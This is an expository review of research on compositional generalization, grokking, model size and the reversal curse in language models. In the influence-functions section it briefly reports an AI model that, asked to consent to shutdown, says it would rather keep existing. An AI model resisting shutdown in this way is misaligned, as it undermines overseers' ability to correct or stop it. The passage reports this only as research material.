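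Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new combination. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. Suppose training includes "keep only the vowels, then sort" and the test includes "sort, then keep only the vowels". The second sequence is new, but the two always give the same answer, so a model that has learned the first needs to learn nothing more to apply the second.

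Such overlaps accounted for most of the success of models that had to give the final answer directly. Their accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and about 80% when all of them did. In another experiment, the operations were six random letter substitutions, which produced no equivalent sequences. Accuracy on new sequences was exactly zero at every length from two to six operations, even though training included 80% of the possible sequences. Models with 12 layers instead of 3 showed the same trends.

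Pruthi and colleagues used a strict criterion that counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of strings. When they relaxed it to 50%, accuracy on supposedly new sequences rose to 28%, and at 95% it reached 84%. A model that always applied the most similar sequence it knew would show this pattern, because it would be right whenever the two sequences gave the same output.

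This criticism doesn't explain away the results of Redhardt and colleagues, because they defined their tasks so that no two combinations of blocks and strengths produce the same function, and their networks still reproduced the outputs of new tasks almost perfectly. The difference more likely comes from how the parts combine. In their tasks, the blocks are added together, so each makes the same contribution whatever the others are. In Pruthi and Chang's tasks, the result of one step becomes the input to the next, and the training data doesn't include the intermediate result.

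When Pruthi and colleagues did include the intermediate results in training, their models handled new sequences of the same length almost perfectly. In Chang and colleagues' study, writing out the steps reduced the exponent for three-step tasks from 2.58 to 1.76. Both findings suggest that much of the difficulty comes from hidden intermediate results, but the evidence is indirect because the studies also differ in their networks, their scoring and the amount of data for each task. Even with written steps, accuracy fell when operations appeared in positions or neighbouring pairs that were not in training.

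The studies also seem to disagree about how much coverage is enough, but their percentages are hard to compare. Chang and colleagues' transformer needed about a third of the combinations with 50 symbols. With n symbols, the number of combinations grows as n³, while the data requirement grows only as n^2.26. If that trend continued, the transformer would need about 6% of the combinations with 500 symbols, although this would be 3.6 million examples, up from 20,000 with 50 symbols. The 75% level in Uselis and colleagues' experiments may likewise depend on how many colours and shapes they used.

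### From small tasks to large language models

Some of these findings carry over to larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy on a test program rose substantially if the fine-tuning set included other programs that did the same job, but barely improved if it didn't, even with the same number of fine-tuning examples. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not just matching names to answers. Accuracy also improved on a few functions with no known equivalent in the fine-tuning set. The researchers suspect they missed some overlaps, but the model could also have learned something more general.

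Redhardt and colleagues found a parallel in four image generators, which they asked for unusual scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose parts a linear decoder could recover from the generators' activations. Differences in how well the decoder worked accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This is only a correlation, and nobody knows which of the scenes were in the training data.

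There are also good reasons not to apply Chang and colleagues' growth rate directly to natural language, which is far more regular than their random tables. At that rate, a two-step task with 50,000 symbols would need about 120 billion examples. In natural language, however, the same fact can serve as the first step of one question and the second step of another, and many operations give the same result in either order. A model that exploits such regularities, which Chang and colleagues describe as separate routes to generalization, could need much less data.

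Large language models are also far bigger than the networks these researchers trained from scratch, and they start each new task with knowledge from earlier training. Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained image models, including CLIP, handled unseen combinations better than a network trained from scratch, although the pretrained models also improved with more training combinations. Experimenters can't easily control coverage in pretraining itself because, as Redhardt and colleagues point out, they would need to know the process that generates the data, which is mostly unknown for real text and images.

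## Do larger models learn more general procedures?

The rival to the coverage explanation is that a network replaces memorized answers with a general procedure once it has enough capacity, varied enough data or enough training. Researchers have observed this change in small networks, and in one case they worked out the procedure almost completely. It is harder to show that increasing a network's size causes the change.

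### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all its training questions right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. This late improvement is called grokking.

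The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Five steps make 257.1° and four make 205.7°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Add the angles by multiplying those stored values, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y. The total is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°.
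3. Give each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 2 lies at exactly 102.9° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62, and the rest score less.
4. Output the answer with the highest score, which is 2.

The 113 positions on the circle are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them by doing the calculation at five frequencies at once. At these frequencies, adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the circle instead of one. If the five scores have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

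Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the circular procedure developed gradually while the network still held the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed those answers. The networks did not grok without a penalty of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

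### Why there should be a critical amount of data

If the network already answers every training question correctly, why does it change at all? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) · (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm measures the overall size of the parameters, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is a part of the network that computes answers. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it can produce equally confident answers with a smaller norm. When two circuits answer the training questions correctly, training can still reduce the total loss by shifting the network from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

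A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so its norm grows with the dataset. A general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples and needs no extra norm. Suppose that memorizing takes one unit of norm per example and the general circuit takes 1,000 units for a dataset of any size. The general circuit then needs less norm than memorizing once the dataset passes a critical size of 1,000 examples. Grokking is delayed because the network learns the general circuit more slowly, even when that circuit needs less norm.

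This account led to some surprising predictions, which Varma and colleagues confirmed. They trained a network on all the modular-addition questions until it answered them all correctly, then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, the network went back to memorizing and its accuracy on the other questions dropped to near zero. This threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy.

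Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They also expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, in which case there would be no sharp switch. The critical quantity in the theory is the amount of data, so the theory does not directly predict what happens when the network gets bigger.

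### Extra capacity also makes memorizing easier

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of varying width on half of all possible modular division questions. They estimated that such networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorizing the training set for a modulus of 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. Networks slightly smaller than this got nearly all the questions right, including the unseen ones, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks also generalized without delay. Only networks larger than these memorized first and generalized later.

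Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Larger networks do both faster, but memorizing speeds up more. According to one of their fitted formulas, a network with twice the capacity needed to store the answers takes about 3,100 passes through the data to memorize them. A network ten times larger takes about 21, while the time it needs to generalize falls only about 13-fold. So once a network was big enough for this task, it found the general solution whatever its size. Extra size affected how quickly it did so and whether it memorized first. Memorizing may itself rely on general mechanisms. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) attributes the faster memorization of larger models to attention mechanisms that they reuse across sequences.

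Increasing a model's size can also make it less likely to learn the general solution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers worked examples in which a hidden rule, a set of eight weights, turned eight input numbers into one output. The network had to predict the output for a new input. It could memorize the rules from training and average the ones that fit the examples, or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights directly and works for rules that were not in training.

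Networks trained on few rules used the memorized ones. The switch to ridge regression came somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, training on more examples of the same rules moved the network further from ridge regression, and above it, closer. A smaller network, with half as many layers and half the width, made the switch between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. The larger network therefore needed about eight times as much variety before it stopped relying on memorized rules. (Making the larger network wider still had no further effect.)

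More recent work also points to the variety of training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several other settings. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the shift depended on both the number of training tasks and how much they differed, and adding layers did not change it. In small synthetic tests, *Too Big to Think* (2025) found that smaller models extrapolated arithmetic rules but failed to memorize facts, larger models memorized facts but failed to extrapolate, and no model did both.

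### Larger language models learn rarer tasks

In those experiments the network had only one or two types of task to learn. A language model has to learn a huge number of things from the same text, which may change how extra capacity helps. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ran what is probably the best test so far. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with tasks of their own. One task was modular addition, with 100 randomly chosen tokens standing for the numbers so that the rest of the text was no help. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible questions and were tested on the other half. The researchers varied how often the questions appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches.

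Larger models learned rarer tasks, and they answered both training and unseen questions correctly. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when its questions were fairly common. The larger models also contained more of the circular features that Nanda and colleagues found. The smaller models trained on the same mixture, so more or better data can't explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network that can represent only as many features as its width allows. Training keeps the features that reduce the average error most, which are those with the highest value of

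utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but a network with room for five starts to learn the rare task.

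In real training, the small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common data erase what it learned before the next one arrives. Larger networks retain more. As this account predicts, the language models learned a task less well when its questions arrived in bunches with long gaps between them, even though the total number of questions was the same.

This is good evidence that size can cause a model to learn a general solution. But the experiments also show that more frequent examples can partly substitute for size, and the researchers suggest that adding them might be cheaper than enlarging the model. Chan and colleagues found that only the larger OLMo-2 models learned to compare the areas of countries, which fits this pattern. The smaller ones might have learned to do so if their training text had mentioned areas more often.

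The results of Raventós and colleagues seem to show the opposite, but their networks had only one type of problem to solve, so they could use extra capacity to memorize more rules. In Huang and colleagues' models, extra capacity reduced the competition between tasks. Size may therefore help mainly when a model lacks the capacity for everything in its training data, as language models normally do.

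### Why two identical models can learn different things

Researchers studying the effect of size usually train one or a few models at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others failing.

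As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trained a single network at each size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or an abrupt one, depending on the seed. Extra size improved the odds of success only above a minimum depth. Networks with one layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on familiar lengths.

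In a test on English grammar, larger networks behaved more consistently than smaller ones but weren't always more correct. The networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Their training examples fitted two rules. The correct one moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, while a simpler one depends only on word order. On sentences where the rules disagree, networks with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it to the whole class of sentences.

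Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of existing Qwen2.5 models and retrained them 80 times on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero, while others scored at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above that level. This is only modest evidence that larger models learn more general procedures, because the copies that scored near zero had mostly failed to learn the answer format.

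### Which documents influence an answer?

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for signs of generality in much larger models. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a particular document were added to its training data. The researchers used influence functions to compare models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would rather continue existing.

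For the smaller model, the 20 most influential documents all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without bishops. For the larger model, two of the influential documents shared a theme with the exchange but few of its words. The top document was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew, and the other described a man trying to survive in a desert.

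This suggests that larger models connect ideas more abstractly, but it is weak evidence that they learn more general procedures, since a model could also retrieve memorized text by theme. Grosse and colleagues warn that their method probably misses the formation of complex circuits, which is the change at issue here. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

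### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic should be a good test of whether language models learn general procedures, because simple ones exist and the training data can't contain every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something messier than a general procedure in four models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They traced answers to short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to individual neurons, the basic units within a layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

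Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others became active when, for example, one of the numbers was even. Together, such rules can pick out a single answer. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another does the same for numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 all score well. Adding a rule for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 singles out 158.

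Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this type. Removing the neurons for one rule hurt accuracy more on the problems that rule applied to than on others. We would expect this from a collection of narrow rules, whereas damage to a single algorithm should affect every problem. Narrow rules could also explain Razeghi and colleagues' finding that GPT-J was much better at multiplying with some numbers than with others.

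The researchers saw no sign of grokking either. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rules accumulated steadily from early in training and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic throughout. Size also made no obvious difference, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model relied on the same kind of rules as the 8-billion-parameter one.

Some later work disagrees. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three pretrained models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by combining rotations, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. The two descriptions may partly overlap. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 responds at regular intervals of ten, just as a position on a circle repeats with every full turn. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in response to an earlier finding of this type that such repeating patterns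 are only part of a larger mechanism.

Studies from 2026 still find heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models use them to compare quantities, but adds that the same model may also contain exact calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work on a pathway that carries the numbers to the point where the model produces its answer. The pathway worked for plain sums but failed on word problems and code.

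Memorized and computed answers can coexist in a network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained networks on data with some deliberately wrong answers. The early layers computed the correct answer, and later layers overwrote it with the wrong one from training. Finding narrow rules in a model therefore does not prove that it has no general procedure.

Nikankin and colleagues tested only answers that the model gives in a single token, and their models encode a number such as 226 as one token. They note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. A model that writes out its working can carry digits from one column to the next, as people do, without having an addition algorithm inside a single forward pass.

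### Showing that size is the cause

Released models such as the two Llamas may differ in more than size. A convincing experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, with each example appearing equally often, and test them on cases the data does not cover. Huang and colleagues did most of this for modular addition.

Training would also need to continue until the smaller models stopped improving, because a larger model may just learn the same thing sooner. In Huang and colleagues' simplified networks, ten times more training made no difference. Their language models trained for only about 50,000 steps, so the smaller ones might still have caught up with more training. Each size would also need many runs. If 30% of small models and 90% of large ones find the general solution, larger models are more likely to find it, but small models can find it too.

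High accuracy on unseen cases can come from a large enough set of narrow rules, so researchers would also have to look inside the models. Removing a general addition circuit should lower accuracy on sums of every kind, including ones unlike the training examples, while removing a narrow rule should mainly affect the sums it applies to. If the large models had such a circuit and the small ones, after the same training, still relied on narrow rules, size would have caused the difference on that data. Researchers would then train the small models on more sums, or more varied ones. If the small models developed the same circuit, they had been limited by their data, and greater size would be one way to make up for that.

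## Why can a model recall a fact in one direction only?

Extra size helped some models learn a general procedure from the same data, but it should not help with a gap caused by a model's design. The best-known candidate for such a gap is the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but cannot recall it in the other. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A common explanation is that the network stores a link from the first item to the second but none from the second to the first.

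### Invented facts in a single order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

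When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 50% of the time. Descriptions are harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0%.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and to a random one. The table shows log-probabilities averaged over three training runs at each model size. A log-probability closer to zero means the name is more likely.

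| Parameters | Correct name | Random name |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 |

In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more likely than the correct one, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A 500-fold increase in model size had no effect, and neither did a much larger fine-tuning set, different training settings or a different family of models.

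The main limitation is that fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents is not the same as pretraining. But Berglund and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure in models trained from scratch. The failure applies only to facts the model has to recall. If the prompt contains the statement, the model can easily answer the reverse question.

### What training on "A is B" changes

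A left-to-right model is trained only to predict the next token. Training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time." makes the title more likely after "Daphne Barrington is the director of" and a full stop more likely after the title. It doesn't train the model to produce the name from the title.

A very simple model makes the asymmetry exact. Suppose the network is just a table of weights, where w(y|x) measures how strongly the cue x favours the answer y. Training on "A is B" reduces the quantity

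loss = −log P(B|A), where P(B|A) = e^(w(B|A)) / Σ e^(w(y|A))

and the sum runs over all possible answers y. Each training step raises w(B|A) and lowers the weights of the other answers to A. The reverse question depends on w(A|B), which does not appear in the formula, so training leaves it where it was. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues of the same result for a simplified one-layer transformer. As the forward probability approaches 1, the reverse probability never rises above the level of guessing.

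Real networks share parameters between facts, so an update for one direction could in principle improve the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A. It would make sense to also add information about A to the representation of B, but training on that sentence rewards only the prediction of B from A.

### The relation or the order?

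A model might also fail because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tested this with small GPT-style models trained from scratch on text about made-up families. Suppose the text contains "A is the father of B" but does not include whose son B is. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A is still the cue and B the answer. In the best settings, the models got more than 95% of such questions right.

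The models could also apply the relation to people who were not in the training data. Given "A is the father of B. B is the son of", a 12-layer model trained on 10,000 families supplied the right name 95% of the time. A model trained on the same families with only one sentence pattern per relation was right 13.5% of the time, so the training data needed variety as well as quantity. Yet even though the models had learned what the relation means, their accuracy fell sharply when a question gave B and asked them to recall A. A diffusion model, which does not have to produce text from left to right, showed no such drop.

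### Training on blanks

Researchers suspected early on that the training objective was the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a reversed version of the celebrity task. GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Masked diffusion models offer a cleaner comparison. Training replaces some tokens with blanks, and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. When "A is B" becomes "(blank) is B", the model must predict A from B, which a left-to-right model never does. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is only half of the explanation, because the reverse question has the form "B is (blank)", with the blank after B instead of before it. The other half must explain why training with the blank in one position helps when it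 is in the other.

Their answer, for a one-layer model, is that B's contribution to the score for A is a product of two terms:

contribution = α · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the stored evidence for A given B, and it does not depend on B's position. The other term, α, is the attention weight from the blank to B, which depends on the positions of both. Training on "(blank) is B" increases Y(A, B), and the reverse question can use the same stored value as long as α is not too small.

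Jeon and colleagues tested reverse recall with pairs of letters in which the lower-case letter always came first in training. With sequences of 10 tokens, a one-layer masked model scored 99.3% in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse, while a left-to-right model scored 99.8% and 0%. The masked model's reverse score also depended on how it encoded position. It scored 11.5% when position was mixed into the stored evidence and 99.8% with a method that only adds a fixed amount to the attention score for each step of distance. Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts in one order also raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

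Masked training does not always enable a model to recall facts in reverse. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) converted small left-to-right models into masked diffusion models and trained them on facts of the form "the child's parent is ...". Without examples that gave the parent and asked for the child, the models named the right child less than 3% of the time, even when training could blank out any word.

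### Two entries for one fact

A left-to-right model can also learn by filling in blanks. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) gave Gemma-3 4B a copy of each fact with some words blanked out, then trained it to predict the complete fact one token at a time. If the blank covers A, the model has to work out A from B. This method changes the training text but keeps the same architecture and next-token objective.

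This raised reverse accuracy on the fictional celebrities from near 0% to 45%. On comparisons between nonsense words, reverse accuracy reached 16.7%. BERT, an older model designed to fill in blanks, scored 86.4% on the celebrities and 60.2% on the comparisons.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also used a benchmark from *Latent learning* (2025) that tests whether a model can learn reversal as a rule from examples. It has 20,000 facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The training data gives 19,800 of them in both directions and the other 200 in only one. A small transformer trained in the normal way got almost none of the 200 right in reverse. When it was trained on text with blanks, it got 99.5% of them right.

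Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets when the researchers allowed blanks anywhere except on A. The models could recall A from B only if they had been trained to produce A when B was visible.

The researchers also tested whether a successful model stores each fact once and uses it in both directions. They compared the network's internal activity just before it answered the forward and reverse questions. The two patterns were far apart, and in Gemma a simple classifier could not tell whether the change between two patterns led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. If so, training with blanks supplies the missing direction of each fact without teaching the model to reverse facts. However, the evidence is fairly thin, because the distances are averages over 20 facts, the classifier could detect only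 linear patterns, and the two measures give conflicting results on whether Gemma or BERT groups facts more strongly by subject.

### Sentences that add no information

Ma and colleagues partly closed the gap without using blanks or reversed facts. They added statements that connect each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", and called these an identity bridge. Surprisingly, these statements help even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

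The table of weights from earlier gives a rough idea of why. Take a single couple, Alice and Bob, and suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob:

| | Cue: Alice | Cue: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 0 | x |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 0 |

The reverse fact is the entry x. Training by gradient descent tends to favour tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. Here the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the model does not store the reverse fact. The identity statements change the two zeros on the diagonal to 1. The norm is then

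√(3 + x² + 2·|1 − x|)

which is 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. Storing the reverse link now makes the table simpler. The cue "Bob" then favours Alice and Bob equally, and the word "wife" has to tip the balance towards Alice. Ma and colleagues proved that this happens in a one-layer transformer, on the assumption that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples. Training on the forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at zero. Adding the identity bridge raised it to about 50%, and a version with parents and children gave a similar result. The bridge worked only when they replaced "The name of Alice is Alice" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and it worked best when each forward fact appeared six times. Accuracy was near 100% for names that were single-token numbers but only 10% for names of three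 tokens. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

The successful wording fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to produce "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob, which is close to training it on the reverse fact. The result therefore doesn't show that forward facts alone are enough, but it does show that an ordinary left-to-right transformer can store a link that its training data never states.

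### The binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, instead attribute the failure to how transformers represent people and things. They first gave each entity its own symbol instead of a name and trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and others in only one. Surprisingly, the models learned to reverse the one-way facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98 for models with 1 to 18 layers.

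It is unclear why this worked when the 19,800 two-way facts in the *Latent learning* benchmark did not. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best result on the test questions at any point, which makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Still, a network that shares parameters between facts can learn reversal as a rule, so their result contradicts the simple table, in which learning a fact in one direction never helps with recalling it in the other.

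When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0% at every depth they tried. They suggest two causes. The first is inconsistency. A model recognizes "Mary Stone" in its early layers when she is the subject of a question, but produces her name in its late layers when she is the answer, and it may never connect the two representations. The other is entanglement, which means that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. If a and b are the representations of two people, one training step changes a by

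Δa = −η · ‖α‖² · g(a) − η · (α·β) · g(b)

Here g(a) and g(b) are the gradients for the two people, η is the step size, and α and β are the patterns of neurons that their names activate. The second term vanishes only if the patterns do not overlap. The patterns for Mary Stone and Mary Smith are likely to overlap, so an update meant for one person also changes the other.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the representation of the answer instead of its name. This made reversal possible, but performance dropped as the network got deeper or as more people shared a name. Widening the network from 768 to 1,280 units helped only slightly. Replacing the wider layers with a memory layer that keeps names apart helped a great deal, even though the number of parameters stayed about the same. The memory layer did not help when the network still predicted names.

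These experiments are the best evidence that architecture matters, since changing the design did far more than adding capacity. But the networks were small, and the researchers had to know in advance where each entity's representation would be. The account also doesn't easily explain why putting blanks in the training text is enough for an unmodified Gemma to answer many reverse questions.

### Recognizing an answer without recalling it

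The gap is much smaller for real facts in large models. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting for each model only the facts it could complete when shown the original passage up to the answer. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions, which follow the order of the original text, and 74% on reverse ones. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

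The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

That conclusion does not follow, because one-way storage would produce the same pattern. Multiple choice lets a model answer a reverse question by recalling facts in the direction it stored them. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options. A model that can only get from the band to the club can still recall where each listed band first played and pick the one that matches.

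Seo and Lim used this method to get reverse answers out of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested 512 parents, each with 64 possible children. When they scored each child by how likely the child's name was after "the parent's child is", corrected for how common the name is, the top choice was correct about 74% of the time. When they instead scored each child by how likely the parent's name was after "the child's parent is", this rose to 88%. For the actress Susana Dosamantes, the first method chose Odiseo Bichir, and the second correctly chose the singer Paulina Rubio.

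Even the first method did far better than guessing, which would be right less than 2% of the time if each parent had one child on the list. With Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, by contrast, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Shared surnames may explain some of the difference, and the models may also have seen many of the parent-child facts in both directions.

### Does web text supply the missing direction?

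Berglund and colleagues suggested that large training sets mask the reversal curse because they state many facts in both orders. If GPT-5 could recall a fact in reverse only after training on it in that order, Calderon and colleagues' result would imply that roughly 89% of the facts it recalled directly (74 divided by 82.9) appeared in both orders in its training data. This is plausible for facts from Wikipedia, which many other pages repeat, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. The figure would be lower if the model can reach the answer in other ways.

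Indirect evidence supports the idea. Writers usually mention the famous person first, so text should favour the direction from the famous person to the obscure one. Seo and Lim found that models did better when going from the more notable person to the other, whether that person was the parent or the child. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in symmetric relations, such as being twin towns. Where the rarer town appeared 1,000 to 10,000 times in the pretraining data, models scored about 0.49 on questions that started from the more common town and 0.38 on those that started from the rarer one. The pattern was weak or absent for countries and regions that border each other.

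Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had produced and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33%, even with ten attempts at each. This gap also fits the order in which web pages present such facts, since few begin with an actor's mother. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't measure progress between the two models, because they were tested on such different facts.

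Web text can also help a model recall a fact in reverse without stating it that way. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the model could get back to 155 by first producing 79, which also comes right before 155. Repeated phrases, such as the title of a poem, may provide the same route in ordinary documents. This route needs at least one intermediate token, so it should be easier for models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, but the improvement could also have come from generating likely answers and checking each one in the direction the model had learned.

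Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the entire internet would not supply every fact in both directions, because so many facts appear only rarely. They propose training on each text a second time, with the words in reverse order but names left intact. With the same computing power, models trained this way did much better on reversal tasks than models trained the standard way.

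### Is one-way storage an architectural limit?

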